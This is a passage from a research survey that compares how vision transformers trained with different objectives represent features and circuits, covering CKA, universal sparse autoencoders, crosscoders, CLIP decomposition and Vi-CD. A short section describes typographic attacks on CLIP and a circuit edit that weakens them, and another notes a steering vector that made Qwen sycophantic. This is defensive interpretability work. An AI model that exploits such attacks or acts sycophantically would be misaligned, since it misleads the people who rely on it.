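Shekhar and colleagues then asked whether the objective matters more than the architecture, and concluded that it does for both joint embedding and reconstruction. A ViT and a convolutional network that both learned by joint embedding were consistently more similar than two ViTs with different objectives. The evidence is weaker for reconstruction. A ViT and a convolutional network trained that way scored about the same as the two ViTs when the layers were at similar depths, and were clearly more similar only when the layers were far apart in depth.

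MSN, which combines masked images with a joint-embedding loss, was more similar to the joint-embedding models than to MAE. This suggests that what a model has to predict matters more than hiding patches, which is probably not what makes MAE different.

MAE also spreads information about object classes over more layers. A linear classifier on the last layer's class token reached 67.7 per cent on ImageNet, and one on the class tokens from every layer reached 70.1 per cent. For DINO, using all the layers lowered accuracy from 77.8 to 77.2 per cent. A researcher who looks for a "dog" feature only in the last layer might therefore find it in DINO but miss part of it in MAE. Fine-tuning MAE on labels moved class information into the last layer and made the model more similar to the joint-embedding models.

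*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) covered more objectives, with six ViTs: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT, which is another reconstruction method. In the last layer, the joint-embedding models were more similar to the supervised and caption-trained ones than the reconstruction models were. But Walmer and colleagues also reported "non-trivial similarity" between reconstruction and joint embedding, whereas Shekhar and colleagues described the two as "very dissimilar". CKA has no agreed threshold for calling two layers similar, so both descriptions could fit the same scores. The six models also learned from different datasets, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

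Walmer and colleagues' study of attention heads bears more directly on circuits. In all six models, they found heads that each attend to the adjacent patch in a fixed direction. They argue that ViTs need such heads because ViTs, unlike convolutional networks, have no built-in way to check whether one feature is directly left of or above another. A head like this could help join the pieces of a line across patches. Finding this type of head in every model is good evidence that it carries over, but doesn't show whether the models use it in the same circuits.

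### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis covers even models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. The evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' capability. If the hypothesis is true, differences between pretraining objectives might matter less in larger models.

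*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the rise in CKA came from the size of the models. Wider layers score higher by chance. For two layers of d independent random neurons compared on n images, CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.43 for 768 neurons and 1,024 images. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 24-layer models give 576.

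To correct for both effects, they shuffle one model's images, so that its activations for a dog might be paired with the other model's activations for a bus, and then recompute the highest score over all layers. Repeating this many times shows what chance alone produces. If τ is the score that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, the corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example.

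Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The vision models included supervised ViTs, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. A simpler measure counts how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models have in common. It kept its trend after the correction, with a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

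This criticism applies less to the older studies than to the hypothesis itself. Shekhar and colleagues' three ViTs have the same width and depth, so chance should raise each pair's score by about the same amount and can't easily explain why MAE differs from the other two. Their comparisons between ViTs and convolutional networks are more open to it. Raghu and colleagues used an unbiased estimator for the terms in CKA, which should remove much of the effect of width.

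*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduced a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and calculates the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the same correction for chance, this measure also rose with capability.

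They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its length:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are the rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ now makes the comparison stricter. If a link has a length of 0.5 in one model and 0.6 in the other, its weight is 0.83 with τ = 1 and almost zero with τ = 0.01. As the comparison became stricter, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened for both neighbours and trees. Some of this is unsurprising, because the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, gives almost no weight to links whose lengths differ by even 1 per cent. Still, both groups agree that models converge much more on which things are alike than on how alike they are.

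These studies compare vision models with text models, so they don't directly measure the similarity between DINOv2 and CLIP. Two encoders can also place the same images near each other while relying on different cues. CKA has the same limitation, because both measures compare a layer's activations without testing which earlier features produced them or how later layers use them.

### One dictionary for three models

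A more detailed approach is to match individual features. Rosetta Neurons (2023) searches trained vision models for neurons whose activations correlate across the same image regions. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one sparse autoencoder on several models, so that its features would match from the start.

Their universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) covers a DINOv2 model, a SigLIP model and a supervised ViT. It has 6,144 units and works on the patch tokens of the last layer. Thasarathan and colleagues dropped the class tokens, because SigLIP has none, and resampled DINOv2's grid of patches to line up with the others. Each model has its own encoder and its own decoder, but all three share the list of units between them. The encoder of model i turns its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ into a sparse code Z:

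Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

The decoder of every model j then has to rebuild that model's activations from the same code, and the loss adds up the errors:

L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Each training step picks one model at random to do the encoding. Suppose it picks SigLIP, and SigLIP's encoder switches on unit 812 for a patch that shows a dog's ear. The loss is lowest if unit 812 helps to rebuild what SigLIP, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT each computed for this patch. The step then updates SigLIP's encoder and decoder. When a later step picks DINOv2, the loss is again lowest if the encoder uses unit 812 for dogs' ears.

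The first test is whether a code from one model can rebuild the activations of another. Thasarathan and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variance that the reconstruction explains. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average. All the scores between models were positive, which shows only that the code carries some shared information. On ImageNet, the USAE scored 0.77 overall for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the supervised ViT. Separately trained SAEs reached about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two. Roughly 40 per cent of the variance in SigLIP and the supervised ViT therefore lies outside the shared dictionary, and the USAE can't show whether that part is similar or different across models.

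The second test is whether the three models use the same units. Firing entropy measures how evenly a unit's activity is divided among them:

FE = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where M is the number of models and pᵢ is model i's share of all the times the unit fires. A unit that fires 300 times in each model scores 1. One that fires 450 times in two models and never in the third scores 0.63, and one that fires in a single model scores 0. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 units were at the top of the scale. There was a second peak near 0.6, where units favour two of the models, and very few units scored below 0.2.

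Entropy depends only on how often a unit fires in each model, so a unit could score 1 while firing on completely different patches in each. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore measured how often a unit fires on the same patch in all three models. When a unit fires in DINOv2, it fires in all three 27 per cent of the time on average. The figure is 34 per cent for SigLIP and 33 per cent for the supervised ViT. For the 100 or so most important units, it is between 50 and 80 per cent. The dictionary therefore has a core of units that often fire on the same patches in all three models, and many more that do so less often.

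Thasarathan and colleagues also found that units which fire together more often tend to be more important. They defined a unit's importance as the squared length of its decoder vector after multiplying the vector by the unit's average activation. The correlation was 0.63 over all units and 0.89 among those that fired together at least 1,000 times. Part of this correlation probably follows from the definition, because a unit that fires often has a higher average activation and more chances to fire together with its counterparts. The measure also concerns how well the dictionary reconstructs a layer's activations. Showing that shared features matter more for the models' behaviour would require switching them off and measuring the outputs.

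The low-entropy units show the most interesting differences between the objectives. Some fired only for DINOv2, on lines that converge towards a vanishing point, surfaces that slope uphill, scenes viewed at an angle, and the top faces of box-shaped objects. Thasarathan and colleagues link them to DINOv2's training on different crops and hidden patches. Some SigLIP units responded to both a thing and its written form, one to star shapes and the word "star", and another to musical instruments and printed notes. This is what one would expect from training on captions, and it resembles the mix of pictures and text that Ding and colleagues found in circuits for icons. But the three models also learned from different images, and DINOv2's curated dataset might favour geometry regardless of the training objective.

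A shared unit can also hide differences in what the models respond to. Thasarathan and colleagues generated artificial images that activate one unit as strongly as possible in each model. For a "curves" unit, all three images contained curves, but those in DINOv2's image were larger. This usefully adds to Kim and colleagues' work on curve circuits. Radial tuning curves for the shared unit would show how much the three detectors differ in the curve sizes and orientations they respond to.

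### Making the models use the same units

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, found the USAE's matches too loose. *SPARC* makes all the models use the same units for the same image. Each encoder first scores every unit, as before. In a step the paper calls Global TopK, SPARC then adds each unit's scores across the models, keeps the k units with the highest totals, and switches off the others in every model.

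Suppose a stripes unit has an activation of 5 in a DINO encoder and 1 in CLIP, while a fur unit has an activation of 4 in both. If the most active unit were selected separately for each model, it would be stripes for DINO and fur for CLIP. Selecting one unit by total activation gives fur for both, because its total is 8 and the total for stripes is 6. The selected unit's activation can still differ between models, because each model keeps its own value.

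SPARC adds a second loss, which trains each model's code to reconstruct the activations of the others. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on a DINO image encoder and CLIP's image and text encoders, using the Open Images dataset. To test whether a unit has the same meaning in two models, they took the 50 images that activate it most in each model, counted their labels, and measured how much the counts overlap. If the counts are 40 for dogs and 10 for grass in one model, and 30 and 20 in the other, the overlap is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20) = 0.67.

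| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.80 |
| SPARC without the second loss | 0.73 |
| Each model selects its own units, with the second loss | 0.26 |
| Each model selects its own units, without the second loss | 0.17 |
| USAE | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement comes from Global TopK, which makes every model activate the same units on the same images. A unit's top 50 images in each model will therefore tend to have similar labels, so the high overlap is partly a result of this rule. The rule also partly explains why no SPARC unit was active in one model and dead in another, while about half of the USAE's units were.

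Reconstruction is a better test, because Global TopK doesn't guarantee it. SPARC's code from a CLIP image reconstructed DINO's activations with an R² of 0.56, whereas the version in which models select their own units scored −0.39, worse than predicting the average. But SPARC made CLIP's reconstruction of its own activations worse, dropping it from 0.73 to 0.66 for images and from 0.87 to 0.73 for text. Some of the information SPARC discards may be specific to CLIP.

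The comparison with the USAE is less informative than it looks, because the USAE reconstructed DINO's own activations with an R² of only 0.11 in Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' setup. In Thasarathan and colleagues' experiments, the R² for DINOv2 was 0.77. The USAE was designed for image models, and adding a text encoder may have made reconstruction much harder.

In an extended test, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on ten encoders, including SigLIP and the hierarchical Swin model, and reconstruction between models remained stable. The method therefore works across model families. It could also reduce labelling work, since one label applies to a unit in every model. Unit 279, for example, responds to cats in DINO and in CLIP's image and text encoders.

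### Does joint training create the sharing it finds?

A loss that rewards shared codes can match features that are really different. Each model has its own decoder, so one unit can stand for different but correlated features, such as fur in CLIP and dogs' bodies in DINOv2. The unit then helps reconstruct both models' activations, so it looks universal. Olah and colleagues warned about correlated features like these.

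Joint training can also hide features that only one model has. Suppose a unit that all three models can use reduces each model's error by 1, for a total of 3. A unit for vanishing points that helps only DINOv2 would have to reduce DINOv2's error by 3 to match it. Because the number of units is limited, the dictionary will tend to leave such features out. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure favours concepts which all the models have learned. Their finding that few units belong to a single model is therefore weak evidence that single-model features are rare. The DINOv2 geometry units are stronger evidence that such features exist, because they appeared despite the pressure.

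Work on language models offers a partial solution. A crosscoder is a dictionary that, like the USAE, learns shared features for two models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) assigned some of the crosscoder's units to model A, some to model B, and the rest to both. A unit assigned only to A can't help reconstruct B's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

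The test used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which occurred in only one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder tested learned these exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, which confirms the bias. The divided crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts sooner and recovered more of them, especially when it had fewer units than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed in an exclusive group.

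Real models come with no list of correct answers, so to check the exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then amplified the feature in both models and had a language model rate how similar the resulting texts were. If the translated direction has a very different effect, the feature probably has no linear counterpart. In a comparison of the language models Llama and Qwen, the divided crosscoder had more features with the top exclusivity score than the ordinary one. One of these Qwen features controlled whether the model gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and amplifying the translated direction in Llama had almost no effect.

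The shared features also passed a causal test. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared units closest to it, and combined the matching decoder vectors for Qwen. Adding the combined vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The crosscoder's training hadn't targeted this direction, so the result is better evidence that the models share features than the fact that units fire together.

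Someone could try the same with the graffiti feature that Kim and colleagues switched off in the supervised ViT. If the shared units of a vision dictionary could translate the feature's direction into CLIP, and removing it there also stopped CLIP from mistaking graffiti for freight cars, part of the fix would have carried over. If the translation failed, CLIP might still represent graffiti in some other way. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise note that a feature exclusive to Qwen doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept.

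The researcher decides in advance how many units in the dictionary are exclusive to one model, so dividing it this way doesn't measure how much two models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5 per cent for exclusive units in their main experiments, and training will fill those units whether or not the models differ that much. They report that most features in the exclusive groups didn't capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method for finding candidates to test.

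### Features that change when training is repeated

Because dictionaries also start from random weights, training one again can produce different features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their 5 per cent crosscoder three times on the same two models. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared every time, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared only twice, as did several narrower features about Chinese politics. With only one run, they could have concluded that Llama has no American exceptionalism feature.

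This makes one of Thasarathan and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They compared the USAE's units with those of SAEs trained on each model separately, and counted a match when the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors was above 0.5. For the supervised ViT, 38 per cent of the units matched, compared with 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP. Random vectors produced no matches. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the unmatched units include shared concepts that separate training doesn't find.

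That may be right, but the unmatched units could also reflect ordinary variation between training runs. If two SAEs trained separately on the same supervised ViT matched on 90 per cent of their units, joint training would have changed the dictionary a great deal. If they matched on only 40 per cent, the USAE would be about as similar to a separate SAE as two separate SAEs are to each other. Comparisons between models need this baseline too, because a feature missing from CLIP's dictionary might appear if the dictionary were retrained.

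The units that fire together most often look more reliable. Among the top 1,000, the average similarity to a unit in the separately trained SAE was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the supervised ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Labels for these units are the most likely to be worth reusing. An auditor who retrains a dictionary may have to label the other units from scratch, even if the vision model hasn't changed. The same could be true of the 6,600 features that Kim and colleagues labelled by hand.

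Even a perfectly stable USAE would cover only the last layer of each model. It could show that DINOv2 and SigLIP both end up with a feature for dogs' faces, but it has no edges linking that feature to earlier ones, so it couldn't show whether the two models build it from different parts.

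## What circuit and component methods need from a model

A circuit's edges would show how a model builds a feature, but a method has to start from an output to trace them. Several well-known methods start from class scores or from an image vector that can be compared with text, and DINO and MAE have neither. These methods can therefore fail on a new model that lacks those outputs, even if it contains the same circuits.

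### Labelling CLIP's attention heads with text

Text-based decomposition depends directly on CLIP's objective, because it labels the model's parts in the space that images share with captions. It starts from the fact that the final class token is a sum of what every head and MLP added to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split each head's part further by token and wrote the image vector as

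M(I) = P z₀ + Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ c(i, l, h) + Σₗ P · MLPₗ

c(i, l, h) = a · P W zᵢ

Here z₀ is the class token at the start, and P is the matrix that maps it into the shared space. For head h in layer l, a is the weight that the class token gives to token i, and W is the matrix that determines what the head copies from a token. Every term is a vector in the shared space, so a researcher can take its dot product with any text's vector. If an image has a dot product of 10 with "a photo of a zebra", one head might supply 3 of the 10, and patches on the zebra's flank might supply 2.5 of those 3.

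Gandelsman and colleagues first checked which terms matter. When they replaced the direct contribution of every MLP with its average over ImageNet images, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 fell only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Doing the same for all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. The replaced layers can still affect the output indirectly, for example when an early MLP acts through a later head, because the sum includes only direct contributions.

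The TextSpan algorithm then picks descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers from a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT. It finds the sentence whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats. One head's top descriptions include a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so it seems to specialise in shapes. Other heads specialise in colours, numbers of objects or places, but many have no clear role.

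The model kept an accuracy of 72.8 per cent with 60 descriptions per head and averages in place of everything else. This is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because a head in this model can write in only 64 independent directions, so almost any 60 descriptions would preserve most of its output. The ChatGPT sentences also did better than random directions at every number of descriptions tested, including 10 per head, which is more informative.

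The Waterbirds dataset, made of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, gives a more practical test. Models often mistake a water bird on land for a land bird. Gandelsman and colleagues switched off the heads that TextSpan had linked to location and measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. For comparison, they switched off ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts.

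| Accuracy on the hardest combination (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Random heads off | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads off | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

All three models are OpenCLIP models trained on the same image–text dataset, yet the gain ranges from 6 to 25 points. The method carries over between model sizes, but the heads it finds are much more useful in some models than in others.

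Newer work has removed the method's need for images, though it still relies on text. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a head's weights instead. It uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix W into 64 pairs of directions, one that the head reads along and one that it writes along. Its algorithm then describes each writing direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary. For example, it described one direction as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases.

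A head can contain both useful and misleading directions, so removing individual directions allows smaller edits than removing whole heads. On Waterbirds, removing the directions related to backgrounds raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent. When Gentile and colleagues repeated the removal of whole heads, using zeros instead of averages, accuracy reached 68.0 per cent. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends the approach to a convolutional version of CLIP by analysing pairs of neurons and attention heads. The approach can therefore be used with a different architecture, as long as the model has a text encoder.

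### Borrowing CLIP's text encoder

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, applied text-based interpretation to models that have no text encoder. They studied DINO, DINOv2 and three supervised models: DeiT (a plain ViT), Swin (a hierarchical one) and MaxViT (which mixes attention with convolution).

Swin and MaxViT have no single residual stream of constant width. One method handles this with a program that starts from the model's output and works backwards through its calculations. At each linear operation, such as merging neighbouring tokens, the program splits the result into a sum, and it stops at non-linear operations. This gives a direct contribution for each head and MLP, already transformed by the linear steps that follow. The program needs no new mathematics for each architecture.

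The second problem was labelling the contributions. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained a linear map fᵢ for each component i, so that the mapped contributions add up to the vector that CLIP computes for the same image:

L = average of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first part measures the angle between the sum and CLIP's vector, but it doesn't determine the maps by itself, because many sets of vectors have the same sum. The second part pushes each map towards a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged. Suppose a head's output varies four times as much with shape as with texture. An unrestricted map could stretch the texture direction until the output varied more with texture. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the maps must preserve such rankings of features within and between components, each map has to be a rotation or reflection, apart from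 a common scale.

The maps into CLIP can be checked directly on DeiT, which has its own ImageNet classifier. The researchers labelled each component with ten ImageNet classes using the directions in that classifier, then labelled it again through CLIP. On average, 18.5 per cent of the labels matched exactly, compared with 15.5 per cent without the restriction on lengths and 8 per cent with one map for all components. Ten classes chosen at random from 1,000 would match about 1 per cent of the time, so the maps preserve real information, but more than 80 per cent of the labels still changed. For one component, DeiT's classifier gave mostly furniture and interiors, including wardrobes, desks and shoji screens. The labels obtained through CLIP also included shoji screens, along with a red wolf and a Norwich terrier.

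Some changes may be harmless, since "filing cabinet" is close to "medicine cabinet", but others can mislead. Thasarathan and colleagues found units in DINOv2 that respond to lines converging on a vanishing point and have no counterpart in SigLIP. If CLIP doesn't represent this property either, no text in CLIP's space labels it accurately. A map that preserves lengths can't send the component's direction to zero, so the direction lands near some other text, which becomes the component's label. Because CLIP's vocabulary was the only one available, a researcher could then conclude that DINOv2 has the same kinds of parts as CLIP.

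Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether the specialisation comes from the maps. They used the maps to choose components for a property such as pattern, then retrieved similar images using the components' original outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components retrieved images of leopards, while the fabric components retrieved images of bags made of similar glossy material. So the components differ in ways that don't depend on CLIP's space, although CLIP still determined which properties the researchers could look for.

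The Waterbirds edit also worked on all six models tested, including CLIP. Averaging out the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy from 80.0 to 91.1 per cent for DINO and from 73.3 to 81.5 per cent for DeiT. DINOv2 improved only from 96.7 to 97.8 per cent because it already made few mistakes. This is good evidence that the method carries over, but it doesn't show that the location components in DINO and DeiT do the same job, because they were selected separately in each model.

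A simpler test suggests that differences between models needn't come from the objective. Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out layers one by one, starting with the last. ImageNet accuracy dropped quickly to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but in the models trained on ImageNet, including DINO, it reached zero only after more than half the layers were averaged out. DINO and DINOv2 have related objectives but gave different results, so the training images may explain this difference better than the objective does.

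### Reading patches with class scores

Supervised ViTs have their own vocabulary, the list of classes. The last step of such a model multiplies the class token by a matrix E with one row per class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the same matrix to other tokens and earlier layers:

p = E z

The largest entry of p shows which class a token's vector most resembles, without further training. In seven supervised ViTs, the correct class ranked first for between 52 and 90 per cent of the patch tokens in the last layer. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches in ViT-B/32, the share fell from 60.7 to 0.12 per cent. A patch token's resemblance to a class therefore depends on information from other patches.

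Vilas and colleagues applied E to the weights as well. The MLPs in late layers contain directions that closely match individual classes, while attention layers make weaker changes to more of the tokens. But the researchers only studied models trained on class labels and left other kinds of output to later work.

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested the approach on 25 classifiers and 26 image–text models. For each photograph, they compared the true class's average score on the object's patches with its average on the background, and counted how often the object's average was higher. In CLIP, the score is the cosine similarity between a patch's vector and the vector for the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

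| Model | Images where the object scores higher (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 98.4 |
| DINOv2-B/14 with an added classifier | 94.4 |
| DINOv2-L/14 with an added classifier | 63.5 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 |

In all 26 image–text models, the background usually scored higher than the object. Schaffer and colleagues trained the SigLIP model in the table themselves because the original has no class token.

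The objective isn't the only cause, since DeiT-B and DeiT-S belong to one family and give opposite results. Changing only the optimiser, as with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), can also change the result. In experiments with small ViTs and artificial images, different random starting weights sometimes changed the result, even with the same task and data.

These models don't perform worse. Schaffer and colleagues prove that, in a toy transformer, different sets of weights can produce identical class scores even when the patch scores are right with one set, reversed with another and nearly uninformative with a third. This is possible because attention multiplies a patch's vector before adding it to the class token. If the multiplier is negative, a patch can have a reversed score and still push the class token towards the right class.

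This may explain an apparent conflict with Gandelsman and colleagues, who also made heatmaps from CLIP and found that they outline objects well, labelling 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly when used to segment ImageNet photographs. They measured what each patch contributes to the class token after a head's matrix W has transformed it, while Schaffer and colleagues measured the patch's own vector. A researcher who applied class-embedding projection to CLIP might conclude that CLIP recognises elephants by their background, even though the heads take the relevant information from the elephant. The method would run on both a supervised ViT and CLIP, but the same score would mean different things in the two models.

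### Vi-CD: circuits made of edges

The approaches so far label parts or tokens but don't show which parts feed into which. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduced Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), adapted from a method for language models, which finds these connections in a supervised ViT-B and in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

The nodes of the graph are the attention heads, the MLPs, the model's input and its class scores. An edge runs from one node to a later one if the later node reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Since every component can read from all earlier ones, the number of edges grows quickly. Vi-CD therefore gives each attention layer a single input node that all its heads share, while each head keeps its own outgoing edges. With 12 layers of 12 heads, this cuts the edges into attention from 10,440 to 870 and leaves 2,041 in the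 whole graph. With shared inputs, however, a circuit can show that an MLP in layer 3 feeds the attention in layer 6 but not which of the 12 heads uses the information.

To test an edge, Vi-CD needs a clean image that shows an object, such as a zebra, and a corrupted version without it. An existing image-processing pipeline makes the corrupted version by cutting out the zebra and filling the hole with plausible background. Language researchers can often swap a single word, but a zebra covers many patches. Replacing it with a black rectangle would create an unusual image that might disturb the model for reasons other than the missing zebra.

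Vi-CD then mixes the two runs. For a node v, the input is

in(v) = Σᵤ [iₑ · rᵤ(x) + (1 − iₑ) · rᵤ(x̃)]

where rᵤ(x) is what node u adds to the residual stream for the clean image and rᵤ(x̃) is what it adds for the corrupted one. The switch iₑ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The search begins with every edge in the circuit and tries removing them one at a time. If removing an edge barely changes the score (logit) of the target class, the edge stays out. For zebras in the supervised ViT-B, the threshold is 0.055. If replacing one edge lowers the zebra score from 14.00 to 13.98, the change is 0.02 and Vi-CD drops the edge.

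Żukowska and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of target-class images that the model still classifies correctly when only the circuit's edges carry clean activations. On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD kept nearly full accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges, or about 200. The best alternative needed circuits about ten times larger for comparable accuracy. Like the attribution patching that Kim and colleagues used, it estimates each edge's effect from gradients, but it averages them over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. A version that used a single gradient did little better than choosing edges at random. OpenCLIP showed the same pattern, so Vi-CD carries over from one objective to the other. However, it is slower than the gradient methods because it has to test each edge separately.

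The corrupted images also affect what the circuit contains. An edge that carries information about grass has nearly the same activation in both versions of the image, so Vi-CD removes it. This is deliberate, since Żukowska and colleagues wanted circuits for the object. But when the circuit runs, the other 90 per cent of edges still supply activations from an image with the original background. The circuit is therefore enough to recognise a zebra when those edges carry information about the savannah. Three of the four CLIP circuits in Kim and colleagues' study began with background features. Vi-CD would tend to leave these out even if CLIP relied on them, so the two methods could find different circuits in the same model and both be correct.

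Comparing circuit sizes between the two models is also risky. The supervised ViT's score is a class logit, while OpenCLIP's is a dot product between an image vector and a text vector, on a very different scale. For zebras, the OpenCLIP threshold is 0.00046, about 120 times smaller than the supervised ViT's. The researchers set a threshold for each class and model so that the circuit would keep more than 80 per cent of the original performance. A larger circuit in one model could therefore come from a stricter threshold.

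### Repeating the search

Żukowska and colleagues mined 20 circuits for each of ten classes, using a different sample of 128 images each time. They compared the circuits with Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Circuits for the same class had similarities between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits with 200 edges each would score 0.6 if they shared 150 edges. The researchers take the variation as a sign that the model has several routes to the same answer.

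Circuits became more consistent as the number of images rose from 8 to 128. In both models, the least stable edges came from attention heads. This matters for comparing objectives because Shekhar and colleagues' similarity scores also differed most in the attention layers. If a head's edge appears in only one of two models' circuits, the sample of images could be the cause.

The circuits reflect something about the classes. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shares more edges with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers, and the revolver circuit is closest to those for rifles. Combining the circuits for two classes also let OpenCLIP tell the two apart without further training. This is useful additional evidence because a single circuit's faithfulness is measured only on images of its own class. However, all these comparisons are within one model. The researchers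 didn't match edges between the supervised ViT and OpenCLIP, and there is no simple way to do so because the models' heads were trained separately.

### A circuit for misleading text

Researchers can use Vi-CD to explain behaviour other than object recognition by changing the image pairs. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to a picture so that CLIP names the word instead of the object. To study this, the clean image is a photograph with the word "orange" added, and the corrupted image is the same photograph without the word. The circuit then contains the edges that carry the effect of the text.

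Żukowska and colleagues then weakened this route in OpenCLIP. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the text, then subtracted part of this average difference when the model processed a new image. The table gives averages over 13 words.

| Text added | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | Accuracy on normal images before (%) | After (%) |
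|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 | 2.8 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 | 1.6 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 | 3.1 | 57.1 | 49.9 |

The reported edit strength is the one at which attack success had fallen by 90 per cent, so the size of that fall is weaker evidence than the change in accuracy on normal images, which dropped by just over one point in two of the three cases. The same edit reduced attack success much less when applied to random edges, and sometimes increased it when applied to edges outside the circuit.

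Another test weakened edges in OpenCLIP's circuits for weapons to stop the model from matching harmless photographs with captions that mention danger. The error rate fell from 11.7 to about 5 per cent, but weakening random edges lowered it to about 9 per cent, so some of the benefit comes from weakening almost any set of edges.

Both behaviours involve text, so they suit a model trained on captions. A ViT trained only on labels or images may not be able to read the word "orange" at all. If Vi-CD found no typographic circuit in such a ViT, the likely reason would be that the model lacks the behaviour, and the result would be weak evidence about whether the two models recognise objects in the same way.

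### When the researcher has to add the output

Żukowska and colleagues applied Vi-CD to two models trained with different objectives, but both provided class scores. The supervised ViT outputs these scores directly, and the researchers computed equivalent ones for OpenCLIP using text vectors for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The study therefore supports using Vi-CD on models with class scores. DINO and MAE would first need a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's output.

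Because the circuit has to explain the probe's score, the probe's weights can change which edges it contains. Suppose a DINO model represents a dog's shape in one direction and grass in another, and the probe computes

score = 0.7 · shape + 0.3 · grass

because many dogs in its training images stand on grass. If the images used for patching differ in both properties, the circuit will include the route that detects grass. A second probe, trained on dogs in varied settings, might give grass a weight of zero. The circuit would then lose that route, although nothing inside DINO had changed.

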